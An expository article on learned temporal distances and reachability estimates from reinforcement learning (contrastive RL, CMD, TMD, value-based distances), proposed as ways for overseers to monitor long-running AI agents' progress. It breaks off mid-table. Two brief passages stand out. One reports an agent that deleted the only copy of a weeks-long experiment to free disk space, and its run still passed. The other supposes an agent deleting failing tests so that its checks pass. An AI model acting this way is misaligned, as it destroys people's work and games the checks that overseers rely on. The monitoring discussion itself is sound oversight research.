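# Learned temporal distance and reachability as measures of an agent's progress

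## What does it mean to be far from a goal?

A *temporal distance* is the number of time steps it takes to get from one situation to another. A *reachability estimate* is the estimated probability of getting there, either ever or within a stated number of steps. Both ideas belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. Researchers mostly use them to steer robots and simulated bodies toward goals. A neural network can learn either one from recordings of past behaviour, without a hand-written reward, so they could also show an AI agent's supervisor how much progress the agent has made.

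An *overseer* is a person or system that watches an agent at work and can stop it, correct it or ask for help. The tasks to be watched have become long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. METR warns against reading a time horizon as the time an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task might take an agent an afternoon. Some runs last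 much longer. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, covers agents for tasks that take days or weeks.

Most evaluations of such agents still record only whether the run passed or failed at the end. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run passed its check even though weeks of computation were lost.

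Their wider dataset contains 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error. Steps were roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. So when a run ends in a "fail", much of the work in it may have been built on an earlier mistake. These averages are weighted toward terminal tasks, which make up 1,851 of the runs, and they combine domains that differ. Software-engineering agents, for example, often missed their errors but recovered anyway because feedback from the environment revealed the errors.

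There is still a case for waiting until a run ends before stepping in. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a paper from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, tested whether signs of uncertainty, such as the confidence an agent states in words, give early warning of failure on deep-research tasks. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated failures from successes well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. (AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is chance.) Halfway through, no signal got above 0.60, because the agents kept dropping one line of search for another, which broke the link between early doubts and the final result. The paper recommends using the final confidence to decide whether to restart, which worked better in its experiments than stepping in midway. That seems right where a restart uses only computing time, but a restart would not have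 brought back the deleted experiment. The results also don't show whether an estimate of the distance to the goal would give better early warning than uncertainty does.

### A corridor of eleven cells

A corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, can illustrate the basic terms. The agent starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 10. The *state* is a description of the situation sufficient to predict what can happen next, which here is just the cell number. The *actions* are to step left, step right or stay put. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, such as "always step right". The rule can involve chance, as in "flip a coin for left or right". A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later events count relative to earlier ones. An event k steps away gets weight γᵏ, so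 with γ = 0.9 an event ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as one happening now.

The definition of a state is hard to apply to real agents. A coding agent's state includes every file on the disk, the running programs and the conversation so far, but recordings usually contain much less. Rahman and colleagues represent each step as a thought, an action and an observation (whatever the environment returned). An observation that a directory is now empty doesn't show whether a backup exists elsewhere.

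### Four readings of one run

An overseer who asks how the agent is doing could be asking how much time has passed, how much time is left, what share of the task is done, or how likely the agent is to eventually succeed. The difference hardly matters for an agent that always moves right. At step 5 it is in cell 5, halfway to the goal, with five steps left and certain to succeed.

Elapsed time is the only one of the four that needs no estimate, but it is a poor guide to the others. If the agent paces between cells 4 and 5 for 200 steps before walking to the goal, the pacing adds 200 steps to the elapsed time and leaves the time remaining unchanged. An agent that waits fourteen hours overnight for a manager to approve a purchase has achieved no more of the task than it had the evening before. Elapsed time is also a poor guide to success, since two coding agents may both be fifty steps in when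 one has its tests nearly passing and the other has just deleted a file that it needs and cannot restore.

Time remaining and share achieved look like the same thing from two ends, but they match only if every part of the task takes equally long. A report might have ten parts, nine of which take an hour altogether while the tenth takes a day. At nine tenths done, nearly all the time is still to come. (Somebody also has to decide what counts as a part.)

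A short time remaining also doesn't mean a good chance of reaching the goal. Suppose a trapdoor in cell 9 catches half of the agents that step on it. An agent in cell 8 is then at best two steps from the goal, with an even chance of ever getting there. An agent at the far end of a corridor without a trapdoor is ten steps away, but it is certain to arrive if it always steps right.

The remaining two measures, share achieved and probability of success, are the pair that comes up most often in benchmarks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long command-line tasks, notes that an unsuccessful final state may still contain completed sub-tasks and useful work. If nine of ten sub-tasks are complete and the tenth has become impossible, the agent has achieved 90% of the task but has no chance of finishing it. Conversely, when a research agent abandons an unproductive line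 of search, it discards most of what it had achieved, but its probability of success may increase.

### Hitting time and occupancy

The *hitting time* of a state is the number of steps until a run first reaches it, or infinity if the run never does. For the agent that always steps right, the hitting time of the goal from cell i is 10 − i. For the coin-flipper, which stays in place when it bumps into the end wall, the hitting time varies from run to run. It averages 110 steps from cell 0 and 80 steps from cell 5, so 73% of the expected time remains at the midpoint of the corridor.

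An average of this kind is infinite whether one run in a hundred never arrives or ninety-nine do, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Leaving out the runs that never arrive makes the average finite, but it then ignores the failures. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that hitting times stop working as distances when chance is involved, and uses a different quantity.

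That quantity is *discounted occupancy*, the probability of finding the agent in a given state at a random future time, with near times weighted more:

p(g | s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(sₖ = g | s₀ = s), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s is the present state, g the goal and sₖ the state after k steps. The formula gives the probability that an agent starting from s is at g after a random number of steps k, where zero has probability 1 − γ and each later value is γ times as likely as the one before. With γ = 0.9, the average k is nine steps. An agent that walks right and then stays in cell 10 has an occupancy there of 0.35 from cell 0, 0.59 from cell 5 and 0.9 from cell 9. Each value is 0.9 to the power of the hitting time.

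Runs that never reach the goal add nothing to the sum, so occupancy stays finite. However, occupancy mixes the time remaining with the chance of success. A value of 0.35 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in ten steps, or that it has a 39% chance of arriving on the next step and staying there, and otherwise never arrives.

Occupancy is a rescaled form of an older idea, the *successor representation* that Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced. For each pair of states it holds the expected number of future visits to the second from the first, with later visits discounted:

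M(s, s′) = E[Σₖ γᵏ 1{sₖ = s′} | s₀ = s]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Multiplying M by 1 − γ gives the discounted occupancy. Dayan proposed that a learner should treat states as alike when they have similar successors. Two spots on either side of a wall are centimetres apart, but they may have few successors in common.

M also has a recursive form, so it can be learned without a map of the environment. The entry for s and s′ equals 1{s = s′} plus γ times the average entry for the next state and s′. In *temporal-difference learning*, after each observed move, the learner shifts its estimate for the old state slightly toward the value this equation gives using the new state's estimate. Once the learner has M, it can compute the value of a state under any reward R as V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′. A new goal changes only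 R, so the learner doesn't need to relearn M as long as the policy stays the same.

### One-way doors

Not every number that grows as the goal recedes deserves the name of distance. Myers and colleagues require a *quasimetric*, a function d that meets three conditions for all states x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0
- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The last condition, the triangle inequality, is the most useful in practice. If one recording shows a way from cell 0 to cell 5 and another shows a way from cell 5 to cell 10, the distance from 0 to 10 is at most the sum of those two distances, even though no recording covers the whole corridor.

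An ordinary metric also requires symmetry, d(x, y) = d(y, x). Suppose a door between cells 5 and 6 opens only to the right, and the only way back is a detour of twelve steps. Then d(5, 6) = 1 and d(6, 5) = 12. A symmetric function must get at least one of these wrong, and their average, 6.5, is wrong for both. If the detour is closed, d(6, 5) becomes infinite, though allowing this takes a small extension, because Myers and colleagues define their quasimetric with finite values. If the door instead opens only to the left and the detour stays closed, an agent that steps from cell 6 to cell 5 can no longer reach the goal, which makes cell 5 a *dead end*. Agents on computers take similarly irreversible steps when they delete a file without a copy or send an email.

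### Whose distance?

All these numbers depend on a policy. Myers and colleagues list several reasonable candidates for a distance, including the expected time to reach the goal and the likelihood of ever reaching it, all "under some policy". The choice of policy can change the distance greatly. Suppose an agent paces between cells 4 and 5 forever, and the only recordings available come from coin-flippers. When the agent is in cell 5, it is five steps from the goal under the best possible policy, 80 steps on average under the policy that produced the data, and infinitely far under its own policy.

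All three answers are valid. The agent's own policy is the right one for forecasting this run. The best possible policy is the right one for deciding whether the task is worth rescuing, since an overseer who can take over or bring in a more capable agent needs to know whether anyone could still finish it. A learner gets the data's policy most directly from recordings, though it is often neither of the other two. An overseer who treats the five steps as a forecast will wait forever. The *successor distance*, which Myers and colleagues build from logarithms of occupancies, has one version for a process with a fixed policy and another that takes the minimum over all policies.

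### Contrastive learning and probes

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to tell genuine pairs from random ones. To capture time, a genuine pair consists of a state and a later state from the same trajectory, with the gap between them drawn by the waiting-time rule above. A random pair joins the first state to one from anywhere in the collection. The network scores each pair, and training raises the scores of genuine pairs and lowers those of random ones. This requires no manual labels because the recordings already show which states came later. With ideal training, the score for a state s and a goal g is log[p(g | s) / p(g)], the logarithm of the ratio between g's probability as a future of s and its probability as a random draw. Since p(g) does not depend on s, it cancels when we compare two states' scores for the same goal. With recordings of the agent that walks right and stays at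 the goal, the scores of cells 5 and 0 differ by about 0.53, which is five steps at log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 each. Myers and colleagues use separate representations for the earlier and the later state, so the estimates for the way there and the way back can differ.

A *probe* is a small model that predicts some quantity, such as the number of steps left, from the activations of a network already trained for another purpose. Activations are the lists of numbers that the layers of a network, such as a robot policy or a language model, produce as it runs. A researcher records them along with the quantity of interest, then fits the probe without changing the network. The number of steps left can be read from the recording once the run is over. The probe is usually linear, a weighted sum plus a constant, because a large model could compute the answer on its own, and its success would then be little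 evidence about the network. The probe has to be accurate on runs outside the training set, but even that doesn't establish that it has found a measure of progress. If all runs last about equally long, the number of steps so far predicts the number left almost perfectly, so the probe may only be recovering the step count. One check is to fit the same kind of model to the step number alone and see how much the activations improve the prediction.

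## How do contrastive successor features measure distance?

Contrastive training produces a score that ranks states by how likely they are to lead to a given goal. This score is not itself a distance, but Myers and colleagues subtract two such scores to get one, called the successor distance. They build on *contrastive RL*, a method for training goal-reaching agents that Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. "Successor features" are the network's internal descriptions of states and goals, trained so that together they predict which states come later.

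### Training the score

As before, each genuine training pair joins a state s to a later state g from the same run. The method also includes the action a that the agent took in s, so g is a random draw from p(g | s, a), the occupancy of g for an agent that takes a in s.

A network called the *critic* gives a score f(s, a, g) to any combination of state, action and later state. In each round of training it has to match up a batch of B shuffled examples. The matching runs in both directions: forwards from a state-action pair to the later state that belongs to it, and backwards from a later state to its state-action pair. Training minimises the symmetrised InfoNCE loss:

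L = −Σᵢ log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ)] − Σᵢ log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sⱼ, aⱼ, gᵢ)]

Each fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to a correct match. The loss is lowest when these probabilities are the true ones, and the true ones follow from Bayes' rule. Going backwards from a later state g, all B candidates start out equally likely, so the chance that g belongs to a particular pair is proportional to p(g | s, a). Going forwards, a candidate that turns up all over the recordings is weaker evidence than a rare one. The chance is then proportional to p(g | s, a)/p(g), where p(g) is the overall frequency of g among the later states. Only one kind of score gets both directions right:

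f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / (C · p(g))]

Training does not determine the constant C. The main version of contrastive RL classifies each pair as genuine or random instead of matching, which fixes C at 1. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that exp f* is a value function for reaching g, up to a factor that depends only on g. An agent can therefore choose the action with the highest score, without a hand-written reward.

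### Why the score is not a distance

The negated score, −f*, is smaller for likelier future states, but it isn't a true distance because its value from a state to itself need not be zero. In the corridor of eleven cells, the agent always steps right and stays in cell 10 once it gets there, and γ is 0.9. Suppose that cell 10 makes up 60% of the sampled later states and that C is 1. Leaving actions aside, −f* for the goal, cell 10, is then 0.54 from cell 0, 0.02 from cell 5 and −0.51 from cell 10 itself.

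This "distance" is not a quasimetric, which can't be negative, must be zero from a state to itself, and must satisfy the triangle inequality. Cell 5 is at a negative distance from itself, because an agent in cell 5 is more likely to be there at the random later time than a randomly drawn recorded state is to be cell 5. The distances from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 therefore add up to less than the distance from 0 to 10, even though the route from 0 to 10 already passes through cell 5. The distances also depend on p(g), so adding recordings in which the agent idles at the goal would increase the distance to the goal from every cell.

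The repair is to subtract the score of the state from the score that the goal gets for itself:

d(s, g) = f*(g, g) − f*(s, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)]

Both C and p(g) cancel. What remains is the successor distance for the policy that produced the recordings. In the corridor it comes to 1.05 from cell 0, 0.53 from cell 5 and 0 from cell 10. (Lemma 4.1 in the paper prints this ratio upside down, which would make every distance negative. The paper's own definition has it the right way up.)

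### Converting the distance into steps

A run adds nothing to the occupancy of g until it first arrives there. After that it behaves like a run that started at g, only H steps late, where H is the hitting time. Each later visit therefore carries an extra factor of γᴴ, which gives

p(g | s) = E[γᴴ] · p(g | g), and so d(s, g) = −log E[γᴴ].

If every run takes the same number of steps, this reduces to d = H · log(1/γ). With γ = 0.9, each step adds about 0.105, so the distance of 1.05 from cell 0 means ten steps. The paper describes the distance as equal to the hitting time when the agent can stay at the goal. This omits the factor log(1/γ), which the worked examples in its appendix include. The omission doesn't affect an agent that only compares actions, but an overseer who read 1.05 as a number of steps would think the agent was about one step from the goal.

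The measure also works when the agent passes through the goal without staying there. The walker passes through cell 5 only once, so its occupancy there is small wherever it starts, including at cell 5 itself. This small factor cancels in the ratio, so the distance from cell 0 to cell 5 is still five steps.

Now make the corridor slippery, so that each attempt to step right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Ten successful moves take 10/0.8 = 12.5 steps on average. If T is the number of attempts that one move needs, then

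E[γᵀ] = 0.8γ / (1 − 0.2γ) = 0.792/0.802 ≈ 0.98753 for γ = 0.99.

The ten moves are independent, so the distance is −10 · log 0.98753 ≈ 0.1255. Dividing by log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01005 converts this to 12.48 steps, slightly below the true average of 12.5.

The converted distance can never exceed the expected time. As H grows, γᴴ falls steeply and then flattens out, so arriving early raises it by more than arriving equally late lowers it. The average of γᴴ is therefore at least γ to the power of the average H (Jensen's inequality), and taking the negative logarithm reverses the comparison. The more the arrival time varies, the further the distance falls below the expected time. The difference is tiny in the slippery corridor, but the coin-flipper needs 110 steps on average from cell 0, and its distance with the same γ is only 84 steps. Runs that never arrive count as zero in the average, which keeps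 the distance finite as long as some runs arrive.

Moving γ closer to 1 shrinks the bias and, more importantly for long tasks, lets the method learn longer distances. With γ = 0.99, only about one training pair in 23,000 spans a thousand steps or more, so the critic gets almost no examples of distances that long. With γ = 0.999, more than a third of the pairs are that long, if the runs are long enough.

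### The proof through a waypoint

What made the subtraction worthwhile for Myers and colleagues is that the triangle inequality survives chance. Take a start s, a waypoint w and a goal g, and keep the policy fixed for now. A run that goes to w and then on to g reaches g no later than the two legs added together. (It may have touched g before w, which only makes it earlier.) So γᴴ for the whole trip is at least the product of the γᴴ for the two legs. A state contains everything that matters for the future, which means that the time a run took to reach w has no bearing on how long it will take from there. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

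E[γᴴ from s to g] ≥ E[γᴴ from s to w] · E[γᴴ from w to g]

Taking negative logarithms gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

The main theorem concerns the smallest distance over all policies, and the legs from s to w and from w to g may need different policies. The proof combines them into one policy that follows the best policy for reaching w, then switches on arrival to the best one for reaching g. This combined policy has to remember whether it has already been at w, while the theorem allows only policies that depend only on the current state. But for any single goal, some policy without memory does at least as well, so the smallest distance from s to g can't be longer than the combined route.

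The two sides are equal when every run has to pass through the waypoint. In an example from the paper's appendix, state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both lead to state 4. The distance from 1 to 4 is two steps. The distance from 1 to 2 is one step plus log 2, because half the runs never visit state 2, so the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 add up to more than the distance from 1 to 4. With γ = 0.99, log 2 is equivalent to 69 steps. An overseer who converts a successor distance into steps is therefore also counting a low probability of reaching the state as extra steps.

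The proof also relies on the two legs being independent, which may not hold for real agents because their logs rarely contain the full state. Suppose a log shows only whether a coding agent's tests pass. In most recorded runs, they pass because the agent fixed the bug, and a working release follows a few steps later. An agent about to delete its failing tests is one step away from "tests pass", so a network that obeys the triangle inequality must also place it close to a release, even though deleting the tests brings it no closer to one.

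### Two ways to train the distance

Subtracting scores gives exact distances only if the critic is perfect. A real critic's scores contain errors, so the differences between them may violate the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues therefore train a network whose output satisfies the inequality for any weights. They call this approach *contrastive metric distillation* (CMD) and offer two variants.

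CMD-1 builds the distance into the critic. The best score is minus the successor distance plus a term that depends only on the goal, so the critic takes the form

f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d(s, a, g),

where d is the constrained network and c an ordinary one. Without c the critic could never give a positive score, and likely futures need one. After contrastive training, c has done its job and only d is kept for use. The constrained network compares two things of the same type, so it expects an action to go with the goal as well. The distance shouldn't depend on that action, and training enforces this by shuffling the goals' actions at random.

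CMD-2 starts from a standard contrastive critic, whose score is the inner product of a vector for the state-action pair and a vector for the goal. It estimates distances from the differences between scores, then trains a separate constrained network to match those estimates. Where the estimate and the constraint conflict, training favours longer distances. The network is penalised whenever its distance falls below the estimate, but its distance may exceed the estimate by only a small margin when the state and goal come from the same run. This variant suits an overseer who already has a contrastive model, because it can use that model's features unchanged.

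Both variants use a *metric residual network*, which Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) designed in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. It computes

d(x, y) = ‖u(x) − u(y)‖ + maxᵢ max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)),

where u and the hᵢ are learned functions. The first term is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors and is the same in both directions. The second counts only decreases in h, so it can differ between the way there and the way back. Take the one-way door between cells 5 and 6, with one step to go through it and twelve to get back. The first term can supply one step in each direction, and an h that is 11 higher in cell 6 than in cell 5 adds the other eleven steps to the return trip. Both terms obey the triangle inequality, so their sum does too. Liu and colleagues also prove that with enough functions hᵢ the formula can come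 as close as desired to any continuous quasimetric on a compact set of states.

Wang and Isola (2022) pointed out in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* that the original version of the network squared the first term, and that a squared distance can violate the triangle inequality. For three points in a row, one unit apart, the squared distance from end to end is 4, but the squared distances of the two halves add up to only 2. CMD uses the corrected form without the square. When Wang and Isola trained networks to predict how many links separate pages in a graph of 685,230 web pages, removing the square cut the mean squared error (measured on discounted distances) from 0.0108 to 0.0069. Their own design, which measures the total length of overlapping intervals, reduced it to 0.0011, so the network that CMD uses is not the most accurate one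 available.

### Tests in mazes

Myers and colleagues first tested the distance on a two-dimensional navigation task. They recorded four types of trajectory, each covering a different part of the space in one direction only, and then looked for routes between places that never appeared in the same trajectory. Moving greedily to the nearby point with the smallest learned distance to the goal produced paths that joined pieces of different trajectories and followed the recorded direction of travel. A policy trained on the distance reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. Plain contrastive RL, one of the methods compared, uses the same contrastive features, so the gain over it must come from the constrained network.

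AntMaze is a harder benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze after learning only from recordings. On the large-diverse dataset, CMD-1 reached the goal in 74.5% of attempts and CMD-2 in 63.6%, compared with 54.1% for contrastive RL and 51.5% for quasimetric RL, which uses the same kind of constrained network to learn shortest paths. The advantage shrinks in smaller mazes. On medium-play, CMD-1 reached the goal in 78.0% of attempts and quasimetric RL in 76.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

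The comparison with contrastive RL may not be quite fair. Myers and colleagues say they kept model sizes equal where possible, but they may have taken contrastive RL's success rates from an older paper. The rates in their 2024 paper exactly match, on all six datasets, those that Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2022 for a version with five critics.

A bigger limitation for monitoring is that success rates measure only how well the learned distance guides the agent's actions. The agent can choose well as long as the right action has the smallest distance, even if the scale is wrong or the comparisons between far-apart states are wrong. An overseer would rely on that scale and those comparisons. Neither experiment compares the learned distance with the number of steps the agent went on to take.

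Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, did make that comparison, for a related method that trains distances directly on recorded arrival times. They placed a simulated ant in every free cell of a maze, let it walk to a fixed goal, and divided the learned distance by log(1/γ) to convert it to steps. In their hardest ant maze, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the ant actually needed. A rank correlation measures only whether the estimates are in the right order, and the method can overestimate the number of steps.

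Removing the two parts of the training that tie distance to time raised the converted distances to tens of thousands of steps, and they no longer clearly increased with the steps remaining. Yet the main effect on the agent's performance was slower early learning on the hardest tasks. This result doesn't count directly against CMD, because the critic tested isn't contrastive and its distance is the gap between two internal vectors, whereas the successor distance is a difference between scores. But it does mean that an agent's success in reaching goals is poor evidence that the distance guiding it is accurate, and anyone who wants to read a successor distance as time should first check it against actual step counts.

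### The best policy and the recorded one

The main theorem concerns the best policy for reaching each goal, but contrastive training draws its later states from recordings, so it learns the occupancy of whatever policy made them. Eysenbach and colleagues say this explicitly about contrastive RL. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), which extends the method to sequences of actions, describes the samples in the same way, and Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. If the agents in the recordings were pursuing many different goals, the estimate averages over all of those agents, including ones that were not trying to reach g.

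The gap matters less for an agent that collects its own data, because it can learn the distances, improve its policy, record new runs and repeat the process. An agent with a fixed set of recordings can't record new runs, so it stops after the first round.

A crossroads shows how much the two distances can differ. Suppose the crossroads w is ten steps from s, and g is ten steps beyond w. In the recordings, half of the runs that reach w turn towards g, and the rest turn away and never return. The best policy gets from s to g in 20 steps. The distance under the recorded behaviour has an extra log 2 term, which is equivalent to about 69 steps when γ = 0.99, for a total of about 89.

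Suppose also that every run that turned towards g started somewhere other than s. Plain contrastive training then has no example of s leading to g. The triangle inequality can still connect them because the data includes both legs of the trip, and this is how CMD could navigate between places that never appeared in the same run. But joining the legs does not find the best route, which takes 20 steps. It gives a distance of 89 steps, because the second leg still includes the coin flip at the crossroads.

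Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, set out to close this gap with a method that they call *temporal metric distillation*, or TMD. It starts from the contrastive distance, keeps the triangle inequality and adds two conditions:

- d(s, (s, a)) = 0. Going from a state to the same state with an action already chosen costs nothing, because the agent is free to choose.
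- exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[exp(−d(s′, g))], where s′ is the next state. The distance after choosing an action has to agree with the distances from the states that the action leads to, plus one step.

At the crossroads, every run that turns towards g arrives ten steps later, so the distance from "w, having chosen that turn" to g is ten steps. Choosing the turn adds no distance, so by the triangle inequality w is no more than ten steps from g, and s no more than 20. The coin flip no longer affects the distance, because it was a property of the recorded agents rather than the maze. Randomness in the environment still does, since the second condition averages over everything that might happen after the action.

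The paper proves that applying these conditions repeatedly leads to the best policy's successor distance, whatever policy produced the data, as long as the data cover every action in every state. Data from a small maze can meet that requirement, but recordings of a coding agent will not, since nobody has tried every command in every state of a disk, so the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

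TMD adds the two conditions to the contrastive loss as penalties. In theory, the penalties' weight should grow during training until they dominate the loss, but the experiments keep it constant, at 0.01 in the medium-sized mazes and 0.1 elsewhere. The trained distance therefore probably lies between that of the recorded policy and that of the best one. This is good enough for steering, but it makes it hard for an overseer to tell whether a long distance means that the task has become hard or only that the recorded agents were bad at it.

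The method's results on OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recordings, fit this account. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six training runs. "Navigate" datasets contain long journeys through the maze, and "stitch" datasets contain only short ones. The "teleport" mazes move the agent at random.

| Dataset | TMD | CMD | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
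| Ant, large maze, navigate | 81.5 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 74.6 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 37.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 23.0 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Point, teleport maze, stitch | 29.3 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Ant, teleport maze, explore | 49.6 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 2.3 |

In the large ant maze, TMD's extra conditions did not improve on CMD when the recordings already contained long journeys. On the other four navigate datasets tested, TMD beat CMD by one to four percentage points. In the giant humanoid maze, this nearly doubled the success rate, from 5.0% to 9.2%. The gains are often larger when the agent has to combine pieces of recorded runs into a route, or when outcomes are partly random. On the point-teleport dataset, removing the condition about free choice cut TMD's success rate from 29.3% to 13.3%, and removing the contrastive loss cut it to 9.8%. However, two methods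 that don't learn a quasimetric did better on that dataset. Plain imitation of the recorded runs reached 31.5%, and a method that learns an ordinary value function for each goal reached 44.4%.

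## How does a goal-conditioned value function become a distance?

The method that reached 44.4% on the point-teleport dataset learns a *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), the expected discounted reward from state s when the task is to reach goal g. If the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives and 0 afterwards, the value depends only on how long it takes to reach the goal, and simple algebra converts it into a number of steps.

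### Turning a value into steps

An agent that arrives after exactly d steps pays 1 for the first step, γ for the second and so on, so

V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵈ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

and solving for d gives

d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ.

In the corridor of eleven cells, with γ = 0.9, the agent that always steps right has a value of −6.51 in cell 0 and −4.10 in cell 5. The formula converts these values to distances of ten and five steps. An overseer who compared the raw values would conclude that 63% of the trip remains at the midpoint.

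When the hitting time H varies from run to run, 1 + (1 − γ)V is the average of γᴴ, and the successor distance is minus the logarithm of that average. For a fixed policy, the two methods therefore estimate the same quantity and share a bias towards early arrivals, but errors affect them differently.

### Small errors far from the goal

With γ = 0.99, the value is −63.4 at a distance of 100 steps and −99.3 at 500, and it never falls below −100. Because the curve is nearly flat far from the goal, a small error in V becomes a large error in d. An error of size δ shifts the reading by about δ/γᵈ steps, which doubles with every 69 steps of distance. An error of 0.1 shifts it by about 0.3 steps at a distance of 100 and about 15 steps at 500. At 1,000 steps the conversion breaks down. A value that is 0.1 too high reads as 683 steps, and one that is 0.1 too low gives the logarithm of a negative number,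 so there is no reading at all. (A contrastive score is already a logarithm, so a given error in it shifts the reading by the same number of steps at any distance.)

Where the curve is flat, small errors can also put the readings in the wrong order. When an agent 100 steps from the goal gets 25 steps closer, its value rises by 10.5. From 500 steps away, the same progress raises the value by only 0.19, so two errors of 0.1 in opposite directions are enough to make the closer state look farther away.

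One remedy is to move γ closer to 1. With γ = 0.999, values run from 0 down to −1,000 and the curve stays steep for ten times as many steps. But the network's errors may grow with the range, so the last column of the table allows for errors ten times as large. Each entry is the number of steps by which the error shifts the reading.

| Steps to the goal | γ = 0.99, error 0.1 | γ = 0.999, error 0.1 | γ = 0.999, error 1 |
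|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 15 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 317, or no reading | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Even with the larger errors, the higher γ adds less than one step of error at a distance of 100 and removes about thirteen steps of error at 500. As a rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ) should be at least as large as the longest distance the overseer wants to read, so runs of 5,000 steps need a γ of about 0.9998. This calculation covers only the conversion from value to distance, and it assumes that training can keep the errors that small.

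### Learning the values from recordings

For any state s other than the goal, with s′ the next state, the value satisfies

V(s, g) = −1 + γV(s′, g).

Temporal-difference learning moves the left side towards the right side after each recorded step. The estimate for a goal 1,000 steps away therefore depends on the estimate for 999 steps, which depends on the one for 998, and so on. An error in any of these estimates can spread to the estimates for all more distant goals.

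*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) explored the link between such values and distances. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) gave a neural network the goal as a second input, so that one network could cover many goals. But most recorded runs never reach any particular goal, and a learner that sees only rewards of −1 learns nothing about where the goal is. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) solved this by replacing the original goal with one the run did reach. If a robot arm was supposed to put a cup on a shelf but dropped it on the floor, the run can still be used as an example of how to get a cup onto the floor.

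Many methods also give extra weight to cases where the right side of the equation is higher than the current estimate. At a crossroads where half of the recorded agents turn away from the goal, this pulls the estimate towards the value for the half that turned towards it. The estimate therefore approaches the value of the best recorded route instead of the average one. However, the weighting also favours runs that were just lucky.

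### Longer steps

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied what goes wrong over long distances in an earlier method, HIQL. In HIQL, a high-level policy picks a subgoal some way ahead and a low-level policy goes there. Both learn from the same value function. HIQL succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts on many of their maze tasks. When they replaced the high-level policy with one that always picked a good nearby subgoal, success rose to around 90%, so the values must have been good enough at short range.

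They then converted the values into estimates of the number of steps remaining, along near-optimal runs of 250 to 2,000 steps. The estimates closely matched the true number near the goal. Farther away, the estimates rose and fell even though the agent was heading steadily towards the goal.

Their fix, *option-aware temporally abstracted* value learning (OTA), updates each estimate from the state n steps later instead of the next one, and charges a single −1 for the whole block. ("Option" is the field's word for a series of actions treated as one.) With n = 20, a trip of 2,000 steps becomes a chain of 100 updates. The conversion into steps needs an extra factor of n:

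d = n · log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ.

With γ = 0.99 and n = 15, an error of 0.1 in the value shifts a distance estimate of 500 steps by about 2 steps instead of 15. Shorter estimates become more sensitive to error, and the same error shifts an estimate of 100 steps by 1.6 steps instead of 0.3.

To check the order of the values, Ahn and colleagues took pairs of states from near-optimal runs, 25 steps apart for the ant and 100 for the humanoid, and counted how often the later state had the higher value. They also tested whether raising γ would let HIQL catch up. In the humanoid mazes, they raised it from 0.995 to about 0.99975.

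| Dataset | HIQL | HIQL, higher γ | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, explore | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
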